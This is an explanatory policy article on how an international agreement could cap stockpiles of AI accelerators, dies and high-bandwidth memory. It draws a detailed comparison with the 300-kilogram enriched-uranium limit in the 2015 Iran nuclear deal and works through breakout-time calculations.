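# Limits on stored AI chips, dies and memory in an international agreement

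## What would a limit on stored AI chips cover?

A limit on stored AI chips would be a clause in an international agreement capping how many AI accelerators, and how many of their main parts, a state may keep in storage. An accelerator is a finished chip package, such as Nvidia's H100, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI systems. Large AI projects need thousands of them. Several research groups have drafted agreements that would restrain AI development by controlling these chips, because they are expensive and specialised and only a few factories can produce them.

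The main weakness of an agreement limiting AI chips is the chips that already exist. A state could close its chip factories, or run them under inspection, and still own a large stock of accelerators from earlier years. If it then withdrew, it could use their computing power immediately while its factories restarted. A cap on the stock would reduce that head start. The model for such a cap is the 2015 nuclear deal, which allowed Iran to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. A cap is harder to define for chips because an accelerator is assembled from parts made in different factories, often in different countries, and most of those parts can be stored. Negotiators would have to decide what counts toward the limit before they could debate how high to set it.

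### Breakout time and the H100-equivalent

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time from a state's decision to break or leave an agreement until it has a stated amount of the restricted thing. Applying the idea to AI requires choosing an endpoint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can compute the time to that endpoint, because it depends on algorithms as well as chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would reach dangerous capabilities. For a limit on stored hardware, a more useful endpoint is when the state has a stated amount of computing capacity ready to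 run. The time to reach it can be calculated in weeks or months from stocks, production rates and assembly times, although how dangerous that capacity would be remains an open question.

The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the rated speed of one H100, so an accelerator twice as fast counts as two. Their draft would require any set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

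The unit is only a rough measure of stockpiles. It measures speed but not memory, so Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, still counts as one H100. Scher and colleagues partly address this by adding a separate test for a cluster's total memory. A harder problem is that a bare die performs no operations until someone packages it, so stored parts need a conversion rule before they can be counted together with finished accelerators.

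### From wafer to server

An H100 begins as a wafer, a blank disc of silicon, in a factory run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips. Machines build up transistors and wiring on the disc layer by layer until it carries dozens of copies of the same processor. Each copy is a logic die, the part of the chip that does the calculating. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives the area of the H100's die as 814 square millimetres, which is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one go.

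Chips in general take 12 weeks to make on average, and complicated ones take upwards of six months, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. These figures include the later assembly steps and transport. Accelerators are presumably towards the long end. Wafers spend most of their time in a factory waiting, according to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website. A working factory therefore always holds many half-made chips, whatever its owner intends.

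Technicians next test the dies on the wafer, which takes two to four weeks depending on the size of the batch, according to the chip-industry website AnySilicon. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, a step known as dicing. Production can pause here for a long time. A store of finished logic dies, cut or still on the wafer, is called a die bank. Patel and colleagues described one in 2023. Packaging was scarce, and use of TSMC's production lines for the H100's generation of chips had fallen below 70 per cent, so Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it could use them, partly to save on price. TSMC was to hold the wafers until packaging capacity came free. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, built up stored dies to keep producing under export controls.

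The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that accelerators use is made separately, almost entirely by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how the manufacturer etches vertical channels through each memory die, fills them with metal, grinds the die thin, and bonds eight or twelve such dies on top of a base die. Small failure rates compound with each layer, so if each layer bonds correctly 99 per cent of the time, about 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks come out good.

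HBM is also slow to make. TrendForce, a market research firm cited in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, estimated that production takes more than two quarters from the first wafer to final packaging, one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. Buyers therefore have to commit early, and a company that orders memory half a year ahead is likely to end up holding some of it whenever another part runs late.

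Packaging joins the logic die and the HBM stacks. In TSMC's process, CoWoS, they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring, which then goes onto a larger base. More than a thousand wires run between the processor and a single stack of recent HBM, too many for a circuit board to carry, so nobody can leave the memory off and plug it in later. There are few public figures for how long packaging takes. ECIA estimates four to eight weeks for final assembly and test of chips in general, and AnySilicon estimates one to three weeks for ordinary packaging once all the materials are available. Both estimates are probably too low for an accelerator.

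Chips may have to be packaged in a different country from the one where their wafers are made. Nvidia celebrated its first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona factory in October 2025, but I-Connect007's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025) reported that the chips still had to go to Taiwan for final assembly. At that time, a US stockpile of Arizona wafers would have been of little use without access to packaging in Taiwan.

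The accelerator is complete after a final test. It still has to go onto a board, into a server and into a data centre with power and cooling, and companies seldom publish how long that takes. Finished accelerators pile up before installation when customers or buildings aren't ready, or when export licences are late.

A large stock of unsold chips can build up for ordinary commercial reasons, without anyone planning a breakout, as happened with Nvidia's H200. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and had produced about 250,000 more by early March 2026, for a total of about 950,000 if it sold none in that time. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had dropped from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 because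 buyers had moved on to newer chips. Nvidia made the additional H200s for Chinese customers whose government had not yet approved the imports.

These figures suggest that it takes roughly seven or eight months to turn a blank wafer into a tested accelerator. Logic and memory are produced in parallel, so the total depends on the slower of the two, HBM, which takes a little over six months. Packaging and test then add one or two months. This illustrative estimate uses industry averages and assumes that the production lines are already running. Restarting idle lines would take longer. Even in a working factory, raising output is not a matter of "flipping a switch", as Yinug wrote for the American chip industry's trade body in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*.

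### Why dies alone are not enough

An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, and according to IFP, the scarcest input sets the number of finished chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100 dies and 300,000 HBM stacks in storage (invented numbers). The standard H100 takes five stacks, so the state has enough memory for 60,000 accelerators and can't use the other 40,000 dies without more. If it has no packaging line, it can't make any accelerators.

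The parts also differ in how flexibly they can be used. A logic die is specific to one chip design. HBM stacks are more flexible. The H200 and the newer, faster B200 take the same type, and IFP calculates that the memory in 100,000 H200s would serve roughly 75,000 B200s. Stored memory can therefore go into a newer chip than the one it was bought for, and its value in H100-equivalents depends on which dies the state can later obtain. Packaging is capacity on a production line, so a state can store the machines but not the capacity it left unused in earlier years.

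The scarce input also changes over time. In 2023, wafers were easy to get, while shortages of HBM and CoWoS packaging limited production. By March 2026, IFP found all three in short supply. Demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity, the HBM makers had sold out for the year, and CoWoS orders exceeded capacity until at least mid-2026. Surplus parts accumulate before whichever production step is slowest. An agreement that capped only die banks, because dies were in surplus when it was negotiated, could miss the main stockpile a few years later.

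### The kinds of stock

The production line leaves chips and parts in five conditions, and the work still to do on each is very different.

| Stock | What it consists of | What remains before it can run AI |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base | Accelerators already running in data centres | Nothing |
| Finished stock | Complete accelerators, not yet in a data centre | Server assembly and installation |
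| Die bank | Finished logic dies, cut or on the wafer, without packaging | Packaging with HBM, test, server assembly |
| HBM inventory | Finished memory stacks, not yet in a package | Packaging with logic dies, test, server assembly |
| Work in process | Wafers, dies and memory moving through the line | The rest of fabrication and every later step |

Installed chips far outnumber the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Nvidia's 950,000 H200s are less than 5 per cent of that number, and an even smaller share of the computing power if the average chip in the count is newer.

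The value of a stockpile limit depends partly on how many accelerators a state already has installed. A withdrawing state could use those, so one with millions would gain little from another hundred thousand in storage, which is a fair objection to limiting stockpiles. For a state with few installed, however, the stored chips may be most of what it has. Crated accelerators are also much easier to move somewhere unknown than a running data centre. Moving them would make it harder for other states to watch them and, if necessary, disable them, which is part of why Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in declared facilities.

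The distinction between a die bank and work in process is the easiest to abuse. Patel and colleagues explain that TSMC keeps banked wafers a few steps short of completion and so books them as work in process. This makes the customer's inventory look smaller and keeps TSMC's factories busier. If an agreement used the same accounting categories, a state could hold a very large die bank and declare almost none of it.

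Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, broken, surplus and retired accelerators continue to count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

### Who has proposed a limit

The closest thing to a stockpile limit in a published draft is Article VI, paragraph 7 of that same text. It would let the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips produced each year. The limit should allow for replacing ageing chips and expanding modestly for approved uses, but it should also keep a state from stockpiling chips that would let it reach superintelligence sooner if it withdrew. The Council would not have to use this power, and because it acts by consensus, either country could block its use.

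A limit on production also controls a stock only indirectly. If the Council allowed a million accelerators a year and 200,000 of them went into storage each year, the store would hold a million after five years without anyone breaking the limit. Other articles would at least make the stock visible. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility, and any warehouse with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to go on a register that each state updates every 90 days. The monitoring also covers the production of logic dies and HBM. But the draft doesn't limit how many accelerators, dies or HBM stacks may be stored once inspectors know about them.

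Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic options of destroying existing chips or ending production. They write that either would lengthen breakout time, but they doubt that the gain is worth losing the benefits of AI chips when inspectors could monitor the chips' use instead. That reasoning is weaker for stored chips, which provide no benefit except as spares.

Other proposals address stored chips less directly. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found production caps in two, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. Their comparison has no category for caps on stored chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists factory inspections that could confirm that a plant makes no more than a set number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a registry in which owners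 would record their chips and where they keep them. No published proposal appears to set a numerical limit on stored accelerators, dies or HBM stacks.

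## What did the 300-kilogram limit on Iran's uranium achieve?

Iran agreed the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took effect on 16 January 2016. The limit on stored uranium is in paragraph 56 of the deal's annex on nuclear measures, *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms". Centrifuges need uranium as this gas, but a chemical plant can turn the gas into a solid oxide and back. Without the rule on other forms, Iran could have kept any amount of enriched uranium as oxide powder.

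Under paragraph 57, Iran had to dilute any excess to the level of natural uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Albright (2016), in *Update on Iran’s Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium*, calculated from inspectors' reports that Iran had held the equivalent of about 12,850 kilograms of the gas, more than 40 times the cap. In December 2015, Iran reportedly shipped over 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kilograms) of enriched material to Russia.

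Finished reactor fuel was mostly outside the limit. Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors didn't count, and neither did certified fuel from other foreign suppliers. Fuel made in Iran would be exempt only if a technical working group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas. The deal also barred Iran for 15 years from running any plant that could convert fuel plates or scrap back into gas. A research reactor in Tehran needed uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent. Foreign suppliers would deliver this about 5 kilograms at a time, and would send the next batch only after inspectors had verified that Iran had made the previous one into fuel or reactor targets.

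### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. A centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound and splits it into one stream with slightly more uranium-235 and another with slightly less. A chain of centrifuges repeats this step until the uranium-235 concentration is high enough. Power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium has at least 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* explains.

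Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Enriching enough natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU, according to *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015). Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put the output of Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the higher figure, 5,000 IR-1s would need a year to enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

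Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade goes into reaching reactor grade. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Enriching to 3.67 per cent, which is reactor grade, means removing about 800 of the other atoms, leaving roughly 190 in total. Reaching 90 per cent, which is weapon grade, means removing only about 180 more, leaving about eight. (This ignores the uranium-235 lost in the waste.) Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter post whose author calls the calculations crude, gives similar proportions. In its worked example, producing 1,000 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium takes about 4,700 SWU, and turning that into 25 kilograms at 90 per cent takes only about 1,000 more.

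The 1,000 kilograms come from a mass balance. If the waste stream still contains 1.5 per cent uranium-235, each kilogram of 90 per cent product requires (90 − 1.5) ÷ (3.67 − 1.5), or about 41, kilograms of 3.67 per cent feed. An operator who took longer and did more separative work could extract more uranium-235 from the feed and would need less of it.

### How much of a weapon was 300 kilograms?

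About a third of the weight of uranium hexafluoride gas is fluorine. According to the IAEA's February 2017 report, reprinted in IRNA's *Amano releases first 2017 report on JCPOA implementation* (2017), 300 kilograms of the gas corresponds to 202.8 kilograms of uranium. Enriched to 3.67 per cent, that uranium contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235.

The usual measure of one weapon is 25 kilograms, but sources differ on whether that means uranium-235 alone or all the weapon-grade uranium. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, use 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which is slightly less demanding because up to a tenth of it is uranium-238. On either measure, the permitted stock contained about a third of the uranium-235 needed for one weapon. Iran couldn't have extracted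 all of it, because some uranium-235 always stays in the waste. Albright and Burkhard calculate that one weapon takes about 1,250 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.5 per cent, so the full 300 kilograms was about a quarter of the gas needed.

A cap could lengthen breakout to the first weapon only if it was below 1,250 kilograms, and the 300-kilogram limit was well below that. Iran's stock before the deal, an estimated 14 tons, was enough for about eleven weapons. Cutting it to 2 tons would have slowed the building of a later arsenal but done almost nothing to delay the first weapon.

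### The cap's share of the extra time

Most accounts agree that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to roughly one year. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives those figures, and Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives 2.2 months before the deal and 12.4 months after. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the cap.

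Heinonen's estimates come closer to isolating the limit's effect, because he held the number of centrifuges fixed and varied the stock of uranium. He published them in March 2015, when press reports suggested that the deal would leave Iran with about 6,500 working centrifuges.

| Working IR-1 centrifuges | Natural uranium only | With enriched gas as well |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | About 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks, with the existing 7.5 to 8 tons |
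| 9,000 | 6 to 7 months | 3 months, with the existing 7.5 to 8 tons |
| 6,500 | About 9 months | 7 to 8 months, with 500 kilograms |

With 6,500 centrifuges, a stock of 500 kilograms shortens Iran's breakout time by one to two months. In proportion, 300 kilograms would shorten it by about one month. Heinonen gives no figure for 6,500 centrifuges with the full existing stock, but scaling up his estimate of three months for 9,000 centrifuges gives a little over four months. By this illustrative arithmetic, cutting the stock to 300 kilograms lengthens breakout from about four months to about eight with the same centrifuges.

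Albright and Burkhard's figures suggest a similar effect. They estimate that breakout would take seven to eight months with 300 kilograms, if Iran also reinstalled the 1,000 more advanced IR-2m centrifuges it had put in storage. For early 2020, with similar machines and 1,250 kilograms of 3.5 per cent gas, they estimate 3.5 months. The cap seems to have added about four months to breakout time in both cases.

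The contribution depends on how many centrifuges there are. Suppose that a weapon takes W units of separative work, that S of those units have already gone into the stock, and that the centrifuges perform C units a year. Breakout then takes (W − S) ÷ C years, and the stock saves S ÷ C years. Doubling the centrifuges therefore halves the time gained by removing a given stock. Heinonen's figures for 18,000 centrifuges fit this pattern. Removing the entire stock would have lengthened breakout from between four and six weeks to only about three months.

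### Why the cap depended on the centrifuge limits

The deal therefore limited centrifuges too. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years, and could not enrich it above 3.67 per cent for 15 years. Defense One compares the stock, the enrichment level and the number of centrifuges to sliders, because negotiators can hold breakout time steady by moving one up and another down.

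The time protected by a 300-kilogram uranium cap could shrink even if the cap stayed the same. Albright and Burkhard's estimate of 12.4 months assumes that Iran would reinstall only IR-1s during a breakout, which they say was also the US Department of Energy's position. Adding the stored IR-2ms cut the estimate by four or five months with the same stock of uranium. Strategic Simplicity finds a larger drop using Iran's more recent abilities. With the original 5,000 SWU of capacity and two new chains of IR-1s installed each month, processing takes about nine months, and the total is closer to a year when it includes the time to reconfigure the machines. With modern centrifuges and six new chains a month, the total falls to four or five months under the same cap. Even an agreement that removed every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium would give only six or seven months. The model is rough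 and assumes that Iran has the new machines ready to install, but the reason for the drop is sound, since faster production makes any stock easier to replace.

The deal's timetable had this weakness because the limit on centrifuges ran for ten years and the cap for 15, so Iran could have installed better machines in the last five years with the cap still in force. *Uranium* reports that some of its contributors expected breakout time to return to two or three months in year 15, while others thought it could fall to a few weeks.

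Breakout time also left out the work needed after enrichment. Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon, which would take several months or longer, and that a state is unlikely to leave the non-proliferation treaty for one bomb. Heinonen was concerned about how much of the year other states could use to respond. Inspectors might notice an open breakout within two weeks, but if Iran concealed it, sampling and follow-up could take three months before any government acted.

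### The uranium that did not count

Even a limit stated in kilograms needed interpretation. Some of Iran's enriched uranium was in waste, and some was stuck in pipes and tanks. *Uranium* had described the 300 kilograms as including scrap and waste. But days before the deal took effect, the Joint Commission, through which the parties supervised it, began making exceptions.

Albright and Stricker's *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016) reported that the Commission had secretly exempted enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste. An unnamed official told them that this uranium would otherwise have put Iran over the cap. The decisions, published that December, classed the uranium as "unrecoverable", according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016). In *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, Albright and Stricker report the US government's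 reply that the limit applied to "usable" uranium. They also cite a former IAEA official's estimate that the exempt waste might hold more than 100 kilograms, though they call this analysis preliminary.

A larger dispute concerned a plant at Isfahan that had converted the gas into oxide powder. Iran had emptied most of it, but about 99.9 kilograms of enriched uranium remained in the equipment, nearly half the permitted total. In its decision of 10 January, the Joint Commission (2017) agreed not to count this residue, on several conditions:

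- Iran had to flush depleted uranium through the equipment, with inspectors verifying, until what came out was no richer than natural uranium.
- Iran had to dilute any enriched uranium that came out.
- The material would be exempt during the flushing for at most 120 days.
- Iran could not build or operate a plant able to recover the residue for 15 years from the start of the deal.

The exemption gave Iran considerable room under the limit. On 18 February 2017, with the flushing under way, the IAEA put Iran's stock at 101.7 kilograms of uranium. Adding the 99.9 kilograms in the plant would have brought it to 201.6 kilograms, 1.2 kilograms below the limit of 202.8 kilograms of uranium.

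Albright (2017), in *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material*, objected that the last condition, the ban on a recovery plant, undermined the first, because the ban would be unnecessary if flushing made the uranium unrecoverable. He suspected that the mixing would be uneven and leave lumps of enriched uranium that Iran could separate later. He had argued in 2016 that recoverability depends on who is judging. A government determined to build a weapon might recover residue that a plant manager watching costs would write off. He still thought the flushing was an improvement on the earlier waste exemptions, which had involved no dilution.

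The amount at stake was fairly small. As uranium hexafluoride gas, 99.9 kilograms of uranium would weigh about 148 kilograms, which is 12 per cent of the feed for a weapon. Scaling down Heinonen's estimate for 500 kilograms suggests that this would have saved Iran one to three weeks, less the time needed to recover the uranium. The precedent was more serious, because each exemption made the next harder to refuse, and for most of 2016 nobody outside the governments involved could check the reasoning behind the exemptions.

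### The breach of July 2019

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran announced in May 2019 that it would no longer observe the stockpile limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits* (2022), and on 1 July the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded it. Its inspectors had verified 205.0 kilograms of uranium against a limit of 202.8, an excess of about 1 per cent.

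The cap worked very well as a tripwire. Iran was open about what it was doing, but the finding didn't depend on Iran's admission, and a numerical limit left little room for dispute. However, the cap could not stop what followed. By February 2020, Iran had 1,020.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, and Albright and Burkhard estimated breakout time at 3.8 months, about half their earlier estimate under the same assumption about the IR-2m centrifuges. By November 2021, the stock of uranium enriched up to 5 per cent was roughly 11 times the limit. Iran had also restricted inspections in February 2021, and the IAEA later lost track of part of the stock.

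### How far the comparison with chips holds

Stored dies and HBM stacks resemble low-enriched uranium in that they aren't usable yet, but most of the production process is complete. Starting from enriched gas instead of natural uranium halves the time to a weapon, according to Heinonen's figures, and removes about four-fifths of the work, according to Strategic Simplicity. An accelerator takes seven or eight months to make, but a state that already has the dies and memory needs only the last one or two. A cap on finished accelerators alone would miss these stocks, just as a cap on weapon-grade metal alone would miss low-enriched uranium.

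As with uranium, limiting a stock of chips gains a few weeks at most if a state's factories can replace the stock in that time. But an agreement could also limit chip packaging separately from wafer printing, because the two use different equipment. Negotiators had no similar option with uranium, since Iran could use the same centrifuges for reactor fuel and for weapons. A limit on packaging would make a large die bank much less useful to a withdrawing state.

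Chips are also easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects, whereas the amount of uranium stuck inside pipes has to be estimated. Parties would still argue over which stock to treat as "unrecoverable", such as damaged accelerators, dies that failed a test, and wafers a few steps short of completion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft avoids the argument over damaged accelerators by counting them until they are destroyed, a stricter rule than the Joint Commission applied to uranium.

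The exemption for reactor fuel is a poor model for chips. Making uranium into fuel assemblies moved it further from a weapon, because Iran would have had to reverse the process to use it in one. Installing an accelerator in a data centre makes it ready to run, so a treaty that exempted chips "in use" would exempt the most dangerous ones. Exempting them would require another justification, such as close monitoring of what they do.

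Enriched uranium also keeps its value in storage longer than chips do. Uranium stored in 2016 is just as useful to a weapons programme ten years later. Accelerators lose value with each new generation, as the collapse in H100 and H200 sales after 2024 illustrates, although old ones still run. A cap on the number of chips would permit more computing power every time a faster model appeared. A cap in H100-equivalents would avoid that, but better algorithms could still let the permitted chips do more, much as better centrifuges reduced the time gained by Iran's cap.

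The most serious gap is that AI has no agreed quantity corresponding to one weapon. The 25 kilograms is partly a convention, and *Uranium* points out that a bomb could in theory use less. Still, physics sets a minimum, and negotiators could choose a cap that was a modest fraction of it. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI, so negotiators would have to choose an amount of computing capacity by judgement. Even a small stock of chips is also useful in itself, whereas a quarter of the uranium needed for a bomb can't make one.

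Iran could accept a very low cap because it had little civilian need for the uranium. Russia supplied fuel for the reactors it had built in Iran, and Heinonen considered Iran's nuclear infrastructure much larger than the country needed. Chips, by contrast, are traded in very large volumes. The 300-kilogram cap was about 2.3 per cent of Iran's previous stock. Nvidia may have held 950,000 H200s in March 2026, and the same percentage of those would be about 22,000 chips, less than three days' sales of H100s and H200s at the rate of the third quarter of 2024.

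## How much breakout time does a stored inventory save?

A state that leaves the agreement with accelerators in storage starts ahead of one that has to make them. How far ahead depends on how quickly its factories could have made the same number. Call the number of accelerators it wants Q, the number in storage S, and its factories' monthly output P. Idle factories also need time to restart, and the first wafers then need months to become finished chips. Call that whole delay D. A state with fewer accelerators in storage than it wants reaches its target after

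D + (Q − S) ÷ P months.

If the stock S is smaller than the target Q, it saves S ÷ P months, where P is monthly production. Iran's uranium stock likewise saved a time equal to the stored work divided by the centrifuges' output. If S is at least as large as Q, no production is needed, so the stock saves the delay as well.

In the table below, Q is one million and P is 100,000 a month. D is zero if the production lines are running when the state withdraws and 11 months if they are idle. These are round numbers for illustration, though the target is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had access to at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

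| Accelerators in storage | Months to one million, lines running | Months to one million, lines idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 21 |
| 200,000 | 8 | 19 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 16 |
| 900,000 | 1 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

If production lines are idle, the first 900,000 stored accelerators save nine months and the last 100,000 save another twelve. Part of that jump comes from treating the target as all-or-nothing. A state with 900,000 accelerators on the day it withdraws can already do nine-tenths of the work, and would be unlikely to wait a year for the rest. But a state whose stock is large enough for its purpose can skip the restart, and other governments won't know how many accelerators that takes, so they can't be sure whether a given stock is enough.

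### How realistic are these numbers?

The 11-month delay consists of three months to restart the lines and eight months to turn a blank wafer into an accelerator, which is the upper end of the estimate given earlier. Eight months may be too long. Epoch AI estimates that factories make an accelerator's logic dies roughly 16 weeks before it ships and package them roughly 8 weeks before. In a separate model of Huawei's output, Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip. With five months instead of eight, every figure in the right-hand column except the last falls by three months.

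Those durations describe factories that are already running. The three months for a restart is a guess, and no public estimate seems to exist for an accelerator supply chain that has stood idle. A restart could easily take longer if engineers had left or suppliers had closed. Output would also climb gradually, and if it rose steadily from zero to 100,000 a month over half a year, the state would lose another three months. At the extreme, Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure it needed if existing chips and the supply chain were decommissioned. With a ten-year delay, a stock of 200,000 would still save only two months, while a stock of one million would save almost eleven years.

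Monthly output matters more for most stocks, and it varies widely. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. It expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators, equal to 880,000 H100s. Chinese factories can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of those Ascends, which have roughly half an H100's speed and so equal about 120,000 H100s. The comparison below divides these annual figures by twelve.

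| Output | H100-equivalents a month | Time to make one million | Time saved by a stock of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 100,000 | 10 months | 2 months |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 1.9 million | 16 days | 3 days |
| Huawei, 2026 | 73,000 | 14 months | 2.7 months |
| Huawei with Chinese-made HBM only, 2026 | 10,000 | Over 8 years | 20 months |

The same stock saves three days at one production rate and 20 months at another, so an equal cap would let some parties save far more time than others. The Nvidia row doesn't represent the United States, because TSMC makes nearly all of those chips in Taiwan. If the United States withdrew from the agreement and Taiwan stopped supplying it, US output would be a small fraction of Nvidia's, and a stock held in the United States would save far more than three days.

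The saving in the bottom row would also shrink as production grows. Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will make around one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese-made HBM. At that rate, 200,000 stored H100-equivalents would save 2.4 months instead of 20. If the agreement let factories expand as planned, a cap that looked valuable in 2026 would lose most of its effect within two years.

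### Stored parts and the scarcest one

A state can assemble only as many accelerators as its scarcest part allows. If it has stored enough dies for 600,000 accelerators but only enough HBM for 300,000, it can assemble 300,000. Its packaging lines also limit how fast it can assemble them.

Those parts let a state build accelerators while its wafer factories are restarting. Suppose its packaging lines are ready, handle 100,000 accelerators a month and take two months from start to finish. The state has its first new accelerators after two months and all 300,000 after five. With no stock, it would need 14 months to reach 300,000, because the wafer factories deliver nothing for the first 11. For a target of one million, the parts cut the time from 21 months to 18, the same saving that 300,000 finished accelerators would give. The parts would save less only if the packaging lines were also idle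 and slow to restart.

A cap on the scarcer part can achieve most of what caps on both parts would. If inspectors limited a state's HBM to enough for 100,000 accelerators, the state could assemble only 100,000, however many dies it had. Halving its dies would not lower that number if enough remained for 100,000 accelerators.

Recent evidence suggests that stored HBM would save a withdrawing state a longer wait than stored logic dies. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced logic dies. Most of the other advanced logic went into products such as phones and computers. An agreement would presumably leave those production lines open, and the state could switch some of them to AI chips without a restart. HBM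 and advanced packaging serve almost nothing except AI, so an agreement would idle their production lines, which the state would then have to restart.

The case for capping only HBM has three weaknesses. The first is that the number of accelerators a state can finish by a given date depends on newly made parts as well as stored ones. If a memory factory that had stayed open began supplying HBM for 50,000 accelerators a month, the state could turn all 300,000 leftover dies in the example into accelerators within six months, without restarting a logic factory. Makers of ordinary memory can also move capacity to HBM, although this takes a while. Epoch AI expects CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, to raise HBM's share of its wafers from 9 per cent in 2026 to perhaps more than 30 per cent by 2030.

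Designers can also do without HBM, though the chip performs somewhat worse. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic die, one that moves 4 terabytes a second to and from memory and one that moves 1.6. Epoch AI infers from the slower version's specifications and a purported photograph that it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory. Huawei aims this version at processing users' prompts, a stage of running an AI model where slow memory matters less. It reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, about half of its expected output. A cap on stored HBM wouldn't have limited production of those chips.

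HBM may not stay scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM, probably through 2027. Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced logic to tighten as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Capping every part would be clumsier than capping one, but it would still work after the shortage moved to a different part.

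### How long would a training run take?

A count of accelerators gives little idea of what a state could do with them. Another way to measure breakout is the time needed to complete a training run of a stated size, in arithmetic operations. Training never reaches the H100's rated speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data, so assume 40 per cent of it. In a month of about 2.6 million seconds, 100,000 H100s would then perform

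100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A stock of 100,000 H100s could match it in about five months without any new chip production. Developers disclose little about their recent models, so larger runs have probably taken place.

Five months may be an overestimate. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at 50 per cent of their rated speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the threshold above which their draft requires approval and monitoring. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months.

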